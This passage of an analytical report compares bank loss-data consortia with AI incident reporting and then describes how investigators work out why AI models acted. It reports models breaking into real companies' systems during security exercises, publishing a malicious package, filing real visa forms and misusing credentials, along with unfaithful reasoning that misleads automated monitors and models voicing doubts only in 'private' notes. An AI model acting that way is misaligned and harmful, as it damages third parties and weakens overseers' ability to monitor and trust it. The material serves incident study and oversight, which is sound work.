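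The other large difference is that bank cases usually have a human suspect. Investigators can question a trader, read old emails, compare colleagues' accounts and trace the money to see who gained. Prosecutors can bring charges, and a court can decide on intent under an established standard of proof. An AI model can't be tried, may make up an explanation when asked for one, and has no finances to trace. The human process often fails too, as it did in the London Whale case. But developers can rerun a model, an option investigators didn't have with Kerviel.

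The boundary rules are meant to stop banks from holding capital twice against the same loss, and they can do this without establishing why the loss happened. A bank can correctly leave a default in its credit figures and never learn that the borrower was fictitious. This may not matter much to the bank's capital total, which covers the loss either way. But an AI developer has to know the cause of an incident to decide whether to retrain a model or fix a permission.

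## What loss-data consortia add, and what they cannot fix

A bank that relies on its own records learns little about rare, large losses. When the Basel Committee gathered loss data from banks in 17 countries in 2008, the typical bank had no operational loss of €10 million or more on file. Banks therefore pool their records through loss-data consortia, which collect members' losses under shared definitions, remove the names and return the combined data. An AI developer may have the same difficulty with deliberate misbehavior, since it might have only a handful of well-documented cases of its own.

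The best-known consortium is ORX, a member-owned group that banks founded in 2002. More than 100 firms submit data, and the recorded losses total over €500 billion, according to ORX.

### From a bank's books to the pool

*Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011) set out how ORX's exchange worked. ORX has since updated the rules, most recently in *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025), but members still submit loss data every quarter.

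Under the 2011 rules, a bank reported every event that cost it at least €20,000 before recoveries. It classified each event by type and business line and gave the three dates that the Basel rules also call for. For example, a theft that happened on November 10, 2003, was noticed on December 15 and entered the books on January 15 would count toward the first quarter of 2004. Each quarter the bank sent its whole history again, so it could correct old records as it learned more.

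Banks also reported their gross income. Without it, nobody could tell whether a bank with twice as many frauds was careless or just twice as big. A bank that left out its US losses had to leave out its US income too.

ORX then ran tests on the data. If a record looked wrong, the accounting firm PwC asked the bank about it and passed on the answer. A working group of members decided whether the data were good enough to release. Each bank also had to review its data once a year with independent help.

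Several rules protected the banks' identities. A bank reported the country of each loss but got back only regional data from the others. ORX accepted old records from new members only when at least four banks were submitting history. A bank that left ORX couldn't withdraw its records, partly because their disappearance would have shown which ones belonged to it.

Under the 2011 rules, a bank gave a cause only for losses of €10 million or more, choosing one to three "alleged causes" such as staff, processes or a systems failure. Laycock noted that an alleged cause "may be the result of opinion", while the other details of a large loss, such as the bank's role, were statements of fact. Most findings about why an AI agent acted are also opinions, and it would help readers if the records labelled them that way.

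### One event or many

A pooled count depends heavily on how a single event is defined. ORX, like the Basel Committee, treats losses with the same underlying cause as one event, but treats several mistakes by one clerk over a period as separate events. A bank may split an event into linked records for different business lines, but every record must have the same event type. In Laycock's example, a disease outbreak in Hong Kong affects three business lines and the finance department, so the bank files four linked records, all as natural disasters.

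This rule is hard to apply to AI. Suppose a model gets around deletion blocks for 500 users in a month. If a flaw in its training is responsible, ORX's rule gives one event with 500 losses. If a reviewer treats the model like the clerk, there are 500 events. If wrong permissions caused some of the deletions, the count is somewhere in between. The reviewer has to settle the cause before counting anything, even though the record is supposed to help establish the cause. An AI pool would do better to store each deletion separately and link those that might share a cause, so that readers can regroup them if the finding changes.

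### What reaches the news and what reaches the pool

News-based archives, such as the AI Incident Database and some commercial databases of bank losses, contain only what has become public. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) suggests how much these archives miss. Banks submitted 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion. Only 1.6 percent of the losses were €20,000 or more, while the 20 largest made up 29.5 percent of the total amount. A news archive would probably contain most of those 20 and almost nothing else. That would be good enough for estimating the cost of disasters, but it would badly misrepresent what usually goes wrong.

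Consortium data has its own selection problems. An event gets into ORX's data only if it cost money and the bank noticed it. Members could also hold back a provision for a lawsuit until the case was settled, because the other side might obtain the record and use it. Laycock describes a bank that dismisses a trader for alleged rogue trading after a €10 million loss. The trader denies wrongdoing and the case goes to court. If the trader wins, the loss was not internal fraud and may not even have been operational, so the bank reports nothing until the case is over. The cases where intent is most in dispute are therefore among the last to reach the pool.

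### Shared definitions, different counts

The 2008 exercise also tested whether records from different banks are comparable. All the banks used the Basel event types, and the Committee applied a common €20,000 threshold for many of its comparisons, but the differences between regions were still very large.

| | Japan | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of losses submitted per bank | 139 | 1,268 | 3,078 |
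| Yearly losses per €1 billion of assets | €13,750 | €129,811 | €387,437 |
| Yearly losses per €1 billion of gross income | €0.73m | €5.13m | €8.08m |
| The same, retail banking only | €0.97m | €5.14m | €4.84m |
| The same, commercial banking only | €0.15m | €2.80m | €2.12m |
| Size of a middling loss | €42,357 | €41,765 | €43,234 |

All rows cover losses of €20,000 or more, and all but the first give the figure for the median bank. Relative to its assets, the median North American bank lost 28 times as much as the median Japanese bank. The typical loss was about the same size in both places, so the gap comes mainly from the number of losses.

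Some explanations for the gap can be ruled out or at least given less weight. All 18 Japanese banks recorded losses below €1,000, while most North American banks started at €5,000 or more, so the gap isn't due to Japanese banks ignoring small losses. Japanese banks earned less of their income from retail banking, where losses are most frequent, but relative to income, the gap was still about fivefold within retail banking and fourteenfold within commercial banking. Poor record-keeping at less sophisticated banks doesn't explain it either, because the gap relative to assets was twentyfold even among banks using or preparing to use the most advanced approach to operational risk.

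Japanese banks may have had fewer costly failures, or they may have noticed and recorded fewer. The Basel Committee refers to their "limited loss experience", which fits both explanations. Some regional differences are clearly real. Brazilian banks, for example, reported many employment losses because labor lawsuits are common there. Similarly, if one AI developer's records showed twenty times as much deliberate misbehavior as another's, the first developer might have a worse model, or it might be looking harder.

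The mix of events in early data can also mislead. External fraud made up 44 percent of losses in the Committee's previous exercise, which covered 2001, but 26 percent in the 2008 exercise. The two exercises used different thresholds, but the Committee suspects that many banks were tracking external fraud before they began collecting other losses, so the early data were more complete for fraud than for anything else. A new pool of AI incidents would probably start with too large a share of security flaws, because companies already have teams that look for them.

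Common definitions are still useful, and ORX told the EBA that banks operating in several countries favor a single taxonomy for all regulators. But a shared definition can only help people classify an event consistently after they have found the event.

### Hidden conduct surfaces late

*Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) uses more than 700,000 ORX losses from 74 large banks to measure how long discovery takes. On average, banks took 251 days to discover an event and another 184 to record the loss in their accounts. The delay varied greatly by event type. The last two columns of this table give a rough calculation of how the delay affects a count of events.

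| Event type | Average days to discovery | Average days from discovery to accounts | Share known after 1 year of records | Share known after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and infrastructure | 77 | 63 | 79% | 93% |
| External fraud | 117 | 81 | 69% | 89% |
| Internal fraud | 299 | 149 | 42% | 73% |
| Improper business practices | 566 | 261 | 26% | 56% |

The calculation assumes that events happen at a steady rate and that an undiscovered event is equally likely to come to light on any day. If the average delay is τ and the records cover a period T, then

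share known = 1 − (τ / T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

Real delays won't follow this curve exactly, but the direction of the error is clear. If a bank has 100 internal frauds and 100 technology failures in its first year of record-keeping, it will know about roughly 42 of the frauds and 79 of the failures by the end of that year. Failures would then look almost twice as common as frauds. The true distortion is probably larger, because the averages leave out any fraud that was never discovered.

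In the years before the financial crisis, for example, large banks engaged in improper practices such as mis-selling mortgage-backed securities. The cost of operational losses, most of it from such practices, peaked in 2009 when Aldasoro and colleagues sorted events by discovery date, and in 2011 when they sorted them by the date the loss reached the accounts. The pooled data available in 2006 would have shown little of this. The losses surged in size but not in number, so a count of events would have missed the surge even later.

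Aldasoro and colleagues had data up to early 2019 but dropped everything after 2017 because banks had not yet discovered or booked many of the most recent losses. Readers of AI incident counts should be just as wary of the latest few months. If recorded misbehavior falls after a new model comes out, the model may be behaving better, it may be concealing its misconduct better, or nobody may have checked the logs yet.

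The delay before discovery varies, though. Banks in North America took 146 days on average to discover a loss, against 403 in Western Europe, and banks found losses faster where a supervision index was higher. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense that problems surface sooner when someone is looking for them. AI developers have an advantage because they can search old transcripts automatically if they have kept them.

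Some AI incidents surface without a search because they harm someone with good reason to complain, such as the user whose drive the Antigravity agent wiped. Others are easier to miss. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and Anthropic disclosed this in October. The department processed none of them, so there was no applicant to complain.

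### More records, the same mistake

Pooling reduces errors that differ between contributors, but not errors that all of them make. If 10 percent of AI incidents are deliberate and every developer files 60 percent of those as capability errors, each developer will record about 4 percent of its incidents as deliberate. With 100 incidents, chance alone could move that figure by about 4 points either way. Pooling 10,000 incidents shrinks the margin to about 0.4 points, which makes the estimate look far more reliable, but it is still about 4 percent when it should be 10.

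If only one developer misfiled its cases, its figure would stand out from the others and someone might ask why, but if every developer made the same mistake, there would be no correct figure to compare against. Lenders had this problem with synthetic identities, because they were all writing off invented borrowers as ordinary bad debts.

ORX's 2011 rules partly addressed the misfiling of operational losses as credit losses. Members had to review every credit loss above €500,000 for an operational cause, such as fraud or a failure to register collateral. If a bank found such a cause but couldn't work out how much of the loss it explained, the bank reported the whole loan with a flag. This made banks search the records where misfiled cases were likely to be. Still, Laycock accepted that two banks might classify the same type of loss differently.

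AI developers could easily share a blind spot. If they all look for misbehavior mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, their pooled records will miss any misbehavior that doesn't show up there. A contributor who uses a different method would then add more than thousands of extra records would. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of recent incidents partly from independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that AI agents had breached. A pool limited to developers would lack the information these sources have.

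### What AI developers share now

The closest thing to a consortium is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about vulnerabilities (such as ways to get around a model's safeguards), threats (such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model) and dangerous capabilities (such as skill at cyberattacks). Recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes.

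The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) and safety protocols. The exchange is confidential, and the update does not give the number of items or describe individual cases. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies next.

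Deliberate misbehavior doesn't fit well into any of the Forum's categories. In the blocked deletion, nobody attacked the model, and deleting files is hardly a dangerous capability. A developer could perhaps report the case as a weakness that compromises the model's safety, but the Forum's examples of weaknesses all involve someone else trying to subvert a model. The Forum's list of capabilities includes model autonomy, but the list covers what a model can do, not what it did in a particular incident.

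The Forum defends the narrow scope by arguing that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage, and that joining an exchange shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report. It considers voluntary channels better for near misses. It also warns that vague definitions lead companies to report inconsistently, and the banks' experience supports this.

Most other arrangements are still being planned. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance intends to set up a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would also focus on threats. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That body could write common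 definitions of incidents if its founders wanted it to. The White House is designing a channel for developers to report incidents to federal officials, but other developers wouldn't automatically receive pooled data from those reports.

The proposal most like ORX comes from Singapore. In October 2026 its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a voluntary international pilot for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses. It would start with shared incident categories and secure reporting, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, said experts would hold talks but set no timetable.

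Developers choose which incidents to publish and how to describe them. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that the six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September included models hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online. A shared pool would need cases like these, but because OpenAI selected and described them itself, adding them to Anthropic's disclosures would not give a meaningful total.

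### Six contributors are too few to hide among

ORX can promise anonymity because a loss could have come from any of dozens of banks. The Basel Committee also protected individual banks in 2008 by withholding medians and other quantiles for groups of fewer than four banks and by combining Australia's data with Japan's in one table.

A four-member minimum would let a pool of six AI developers publish little besides totals. Any split of six companies into two groups leaves at least one group with three or fewer, so the pool couldn't publish that group's figures. It might have to withhold the other group's figures too, since anyone could subtract them from the total. Members could infer more than outsiders, because each knows its own records and has only five other companies to consider. If an incident involves a coding agent with a particular set of tools, only one or two companies may be plausible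 sources.

AI incident records are also harder to anonymize than bank loss records. A bank loss can be useful as a row of codes, dates and amounts. Before the 2008 data left each country, national supervisors replaced the banks' names with numbers and deleted text in comment fields that might identify a bank. The AI equivalent of the comment field is the transcript, which is the main evidence about why the agent acted. It may contain the developer's standing instructions, the names of internal tools and a style of writing that people who work with these models would recognize. Removing these details could also remove important evidence, such as an instruction not to delete anything. Some incidents, such as the one involving 20 visa applications to the State Department, are recognizable even from a one-line summary.

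One way around this is a custodian that reads the transcripts and keeps them private. The supervisors handled the banks' most sensitive figures in a similar way. The figures stayed in the banks' home countries, where supervisors calculated ratios from them, shuffled the ratios among the banks and passed on only the results. A custodian for AI incidents could report the number of cases, the suspected cause and the type of evidence behind each finding. Members would then have to trust its judgment about causes without being able to check it.

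The developers could also rely on confidentiality agreements instead of anonymity, as the Frontier Model Forum does. This seems more realistic for six companies that already know a lot about each other. It offers less protection if a leak or lawsuit exposes the records, so developers may leave out their most embarrassing cases.

Companies that deploy agents could also join, and there are far more of them than developers. They know what damage an agent did and often have logs of its actions, though they usually can't examine the model. A larger membership would hide which company was using the agent, but the model's name would still identify the developer. Leaving out the name would hide the developer too, but would make the record useless for finding a fault in that model.

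Contributors would also need to report how much their agents run, just as banks report their income, because forty deletions in a million tasks is a very different problem from forty in a thousand. Developers may be reluctant to reveal these figures, because competitors could learn a lot about their business from the number of tasks their agents complete, broken down by type of work.

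## How investigators establish why a model acted

A pool of incident records is only as reliable as its contributors' findings about cause, and those findings can change quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic published an explanation of three break-ins by its models, and six weeks later it published a different one. It had the same transcripts both times, but by September it had also run experiments on the models.

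### The break-ins and the first explanation

The break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to get into a practice computer system and find a piece of secret information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

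Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it instead. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and took user data. An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. It searched for the machine and broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognized the company's name.

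Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) The prompt had misinformed the models, the path to the internet was already open, and no model had pursued a goal of its own. The newest model had also stopped without being told to. Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed" what it first encountered was part of a simulation.

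The same report contained evidence against this label. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and Opus 4.7 had continued after recognizing that its target was real. But the trade press repeated the label. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reported the next day that Anthropic attributed the incidents to failures of the testing environment.

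On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two suspected alignment problems to the operational one, but said it was still unclear to what extent the models had realized they were on the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, settled on biased reasoning and recklessness as the explanation. It also withdrew the July claim about Claude's beliefs, saying that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

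The September report added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the harness kept the task running. The model tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime it broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It has studied the fourth incident less closely than the others, so most of the evidence concerns the first three.

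### Reading the chain of thought

An investigator usually starts with the transcript, matching each action to the reasoning the model wrote just before it to build a list of possible explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on what it calls "model forensics", values the reasoning mainly for suggesting explanations, because investigators can't test one they haven't thought of. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same problem, follows a two-step protocol of forming hypotheses from the reasoning and then testing them by changing the model's environment.

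For Mythos 5, the first step alone leads to the July explanation. In 72 percent of its actions, the reasoning described the latest evidence as part of a simulation, and in 27 percent it didn't address whether the evidence was real. It clearly called the evidence real in only three cases, about 1 percent. In one of these, PyPI's protection against bots led the model to write that the site "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. This rules out the most innocent explanation, that the model never considered that the internet might be real, but it doesn't show whether the model sincerely changed its mind.

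Investigators can rely on a model's chain of thought to explain its actions only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output. Researchers often test this by planting hints. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, then gave separate copies the same questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. The hints swayed the models, but the models frequently didn't mention them in their reasoning. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, found the same in more than 9,000 cases across 11 models, which almost never mentioned a hint unless asked, but then admitted noticing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that current chains of thought are neither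 necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint tests exaggerate the problem, because failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. For some models, they found that at least half of the chains that failed a hint test passed a different test of faithfulness. When they let models generate more text, the chance of getting at least one chain that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90 percent in some settings. On this view, the reasoning is often incomplete rather than false. That gives investigators more reason to trust what a model writes, but they still can't treat a factor's absence from the reasoning as evidence that it had no influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that makes a similar distinction, in which a model can look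 faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors.

Faithfulness also varies within a single model. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the step from reasoning to final answer was less faithful when the model was less certain of the answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and datasets. Whether the answer was correct made no consistent difference. The study used test questions. If the result also holds for agents, their reasoning is least trustworthy when they are least certain what to do, which is when investigators most want to understand their choices.

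Training can make a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, less reliable as evidence of why it acted. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of several Claude models, including Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it has since added technical measures to reduce the risk of a repeat.

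A model's persuasive reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. When Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor built on another Claude model, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions with the chain of thought included, and about 50 percent with only the prompts, the actions and their results. With the chain of thought included, it classed the activity as permitted because the reasoning claimed that everything was simulated. The reasoning helped in the case of the internal research model, where the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. It therefore makes sense to review a transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

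### Asking the model

Investigators can also cut a transcript at some point, insert a question as if a person had interrupted the run, and sample the model's answer many times. They can then measure how often the model gives a certain answer, such as admitting that it might be harming someone, and repeat this at other points in the transcript to see how the rate changes during the incident.

For Mythos 5, the rate peaked at about 88 percent shortly after the model committed to publishing the package. It had fallen to about 15 percent by action 250 of 1,881 and was close to zero when the package went online. Evidence that the internet was real accumulated throughout, so the rate should have risen if the model was weighing that evidence fairly. The early peak also suggests that Mythos 5 chose its plan while it could still recognize the danger.

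Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people. The difference is hard to reconcile with a model that holds one settled belief and reports it to everyone. But the effect is modest, and the word "private" may itself lead the model to answer as if it had something to confess.

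When Mythos 5 did admit some chance of harm, investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2 percent or less. Anthropic concludes that at least one of the contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. The model may also have had no stable belief to report. Shkolnikov's models named a secret choice that they had never made, and Mythos 5 may similarly have been composing an answer to fit each question.

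Opus 4.7's answers show how much the wording of a question matters. When investigators asked whether it had authorization to access the real company's system, it said yes 75 percent of the time. They then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, and the model conceded every time that the authorization did not. An investigator who asked only the first question would record a sincere misunderstanding, while one who started with the second might record a confession.

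Research gives no simple rule for how much to trust a model's reports about itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess when directly asked. A denial is therefore weak evidence of innocence. However, *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful* describes versions of GPT-4.1 that began to misbehave broadly after researchers trained them on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose with the harmfulness of their output, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.90, and fell again after corrective training. These ratings may reflect a self-description that comes with the bad behavior rather than insight into its causes.

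In the best-known test of Mythos 5, Anthropic showed copies of the model each tool output (the text that a command or website returned) without the rest of the transcript and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, while the model had judged about 1 percent that way in its original reasoning. This rules out a simple capability error in which the model couldn't recognize a real system.

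However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model often had no reason to raise it. The copies also weren't shown the prompt's false statement about internet access. A model that trusted the prompt should have discounted realistic outputs somewhat, because practice systems imitate real ones.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the model's behavior the false prompt can excuse. Suppose the prompt made the model 99 percent sure that everything was simulated, and each output was 1.5 times as likely to come from a real system as from an imitation. Twelve independent outputs would multiply the odds of a real system by 1.5¹², or about 130, making a real system slightly more likely than not. The outputs of one elaborate simulation wouldn't be independent, so more than twelve would be needed. But Mythos 5 took more than 1,800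 actions, so the false prompt explains its first wrong conclusion much better than its failure to seriously reconsider.

The internal research model gives a fairer comparison, because Anthropic looked at a period when the model was testing whether the internet was real. In its reasoning, the model treated 31 percent of the evidence as real, while a separate copy treated 66 percent that way. The bias is smaller but still substantial. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model concluded 75 percent of the time that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion was not a fluke.

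### Changing the transcript and running it again

Resampling means restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded transcript, often with one thing changed, to see whether it behaves differently. The investigator might edit a tool output or insert a line, then run the model many times. A grader, usually another language model, counts how often the tested model takes the action in question. If a run continues for several turns, another model has to simulate the outside systems' responses. Resampling comes closer than the other methods to showing what caused an action because it doesn't rely on the model's account of itself.

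Anthropic used it on three of the incidents.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package | None | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs |
| | Signs that the internet was real | Still about 45% |
| | Explicit statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
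| Opus 4.7, facing the real company's site | None | Acted against the site in about 69% of runs |
| | Registration record of a years-old business | About 67% |
| | Notice on the system that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model, at the point where it had stopped | None | Backed off in 5.5% of runs |
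| | Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| | Reasoning that opens by stating the target is real | 100% |

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, signs that it was real should have made the model attack less. Such signs raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it acted outside the sandbox about as often as before, in one case noting that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation and "proceeding regardless". Its stated belief in a simulation therefore can't have been the main thing permitting the attack, at least not in the ordinary sense that the model would stop if it began to doubt that belief.

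The explicit statement rules out a worse explanation, that Mythos 5 would knowingly use a real public registry for its attack whatever the consequences. The model seems to have needed to be nearly certain of the danger before treating it as a reason to stop. This behavior fits recklessness well and would be unusual for either an honest mistake or malice.

Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, 55 percent when one of the model's own turns followed it, and 40 percent when three did. It never stopped without a reminder. This rules out the possibility that the model couldn't understand the restriction. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues because it has already been continuing.

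The fall from 90 to 40 percent is hard to interpret. The recorded turns presumably came from a run without the reminder, so inserting it earlier would make the agent appear to have read the reminder and ignored it. A model that imitates its own recent behavior would then keep ignoring it. Models may also give more weight to recent text, which would be closer to a capability error than to recklessness.

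Opus 4.7 responded to different information. It had already written that the company was real, so a registration record added nothing new. It attacked far less often when it saw signs that it lacked permission, which rules out indifference to authorization. But it raised ownership or permission in only 1.5 percent of reruns, and in the original transcript it deleted a user's account without checking. It may have sincerely believed that it had permission, but acting on that belief was still reckless.

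The results for the internal research model undermine the most hopeful part of the July report, which presented the model's decision to stop as a possible sign of progress. In runs from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have needed about 120 more actions to reach a 50 percent chance of stopping. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might not have stopped at all. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

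Anthropic also changed this model's instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every run, the model then quit within four turns of discovering that its target was down. Much of its misconduct may therefore have depended on having no way to quit without penalty, which is a fault in the setup. The same fault probably contributed in the case of the early version of Opus 4.6, which kept trying to abort a task that it could not leave.

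### How edits can mislead

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists three common problems with resampling: an edit may only partly remove the factor under study, it may change something else as well, or the factor may matter only in combination with another. The realism test on Mythos 5 has the first problem to some extent, since many runs ended with the model writing only that the internet might be real. The operator's note to Opus 4.7 has the second, because it gave a new order as well as new information about authorization.

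Some combination of edits will probably make almost any misbehavior disappear, so an investigator who tries enough of them can almost always report that the model was merely confused. It is better to write down what each explanation predicts before trying any edits.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a small example. Investigators asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to commit a simple change to a code library, but hundreds of existing errors blocked the commit. In 13 percent of runs, the model used a forbidden workaround instead of fixing the errors, and the investigators wanted to know why. If it was avoiding work, it should use the workaround less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood the instructions, it should sometimes advise another person to leave the errors alone, and it never did. If it knew that the developer would disapprove, it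 might choose a narrow review that wouldn't expose the workaround, but it showed no such tendency. The investigators concluded that Kimi was lazy, with no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that the last test could have failed for other reasons, since the model might have recognized the test or found it confusing.

For long incidents, investigators can restart the model from successive points to find where the conduct became likely. *Thought Branches* (2025) applies this resampling to individual sentences in a chain of thought, which can help when the reasoning wanders so much that a reader could find support for nearly any conclusion.

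*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier research on agents that describes the randomness of model decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing an incident. Resampling can show that an edit makes an attack less likely, but it can't show why a model attacked in one run and not in another with the same transcript.

### Reading internal activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, can contain information that the model doesn't write down. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* notes that researchers have decoded correctness and uncertainty from activations while a model was still reasoning. An investigator can look for places where the text doesn't match the activations.

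Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which generates a paragraph describing an activation, and a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these, or 19 percent, the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. The template lens found signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control.

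These results hint at unspoken doubt, but Anthropic rightly calls them inconclusive. The autoencoder can produce false output, the template lens only scores single words, and the difference between 11.6 and 8.2 percent is small. A model that has just loaded a real payment page may also represent "real" somewhere without that information affecting what it does next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that one part of a model may drive a behavior while another represents a negative judgment of it. To show that the doubt affected the model's behavior, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see whether the behavior changed.

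The search for rationalization had a similar weakness. The autoencoder repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" in 4 percent of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so these phrases may only describe the text.

A test on the internal research model had a better control. Anthropic examined 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't proceed against a real target and then proceeded anyway. It found a stable rationalization signal in 10 of them, and no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Ten answers are too few to be strong evidence, but the comparison is worth repeating.

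### Replicating the scenario with other models

If the setup alone caused an incident, other models in the same setup should behave similarly. Investigators can check this by giving another model the recorded transcript, or by simulating the scenario and running each model from the start. In Anthropic's simulations, an automated auditor built the environment and a grader classified what the model did.

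One simulation reproduced the misconfigured exercise, with a flag that models could reach only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent, and Sonnet 5 in 12 percent. Because these rates differ so much, the setup can't fully explain the behavior. But every model took such an action in some runs, so a task that can be completed only by going out of scope is dangerous with more than one model.

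Another simulation gave the models ordinary coding and data tasks that they could not finish without testing the limits of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 percent of runs, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to security exercises. Mythos 5.1 did not try in any run. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all the replications, but by its own figures the older Sonnet 4.6 did worse in this simulation, at 70 percent.

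A major weakness of these simulations is that when a model says they are simulated, it is right. In every harmful run of the first simulation, Mythos 5 treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. The auditor was also trying to elicit bad behavior, so the percentages don't show how often it would occur in normal use. Replaying a recorded transcript avoids some of this artificiality but makes each model continue another model's actions. The rankings also changed from one transcript to the next. Opus 5 always backed off at the key point in the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never did in the internal research model's transcript.

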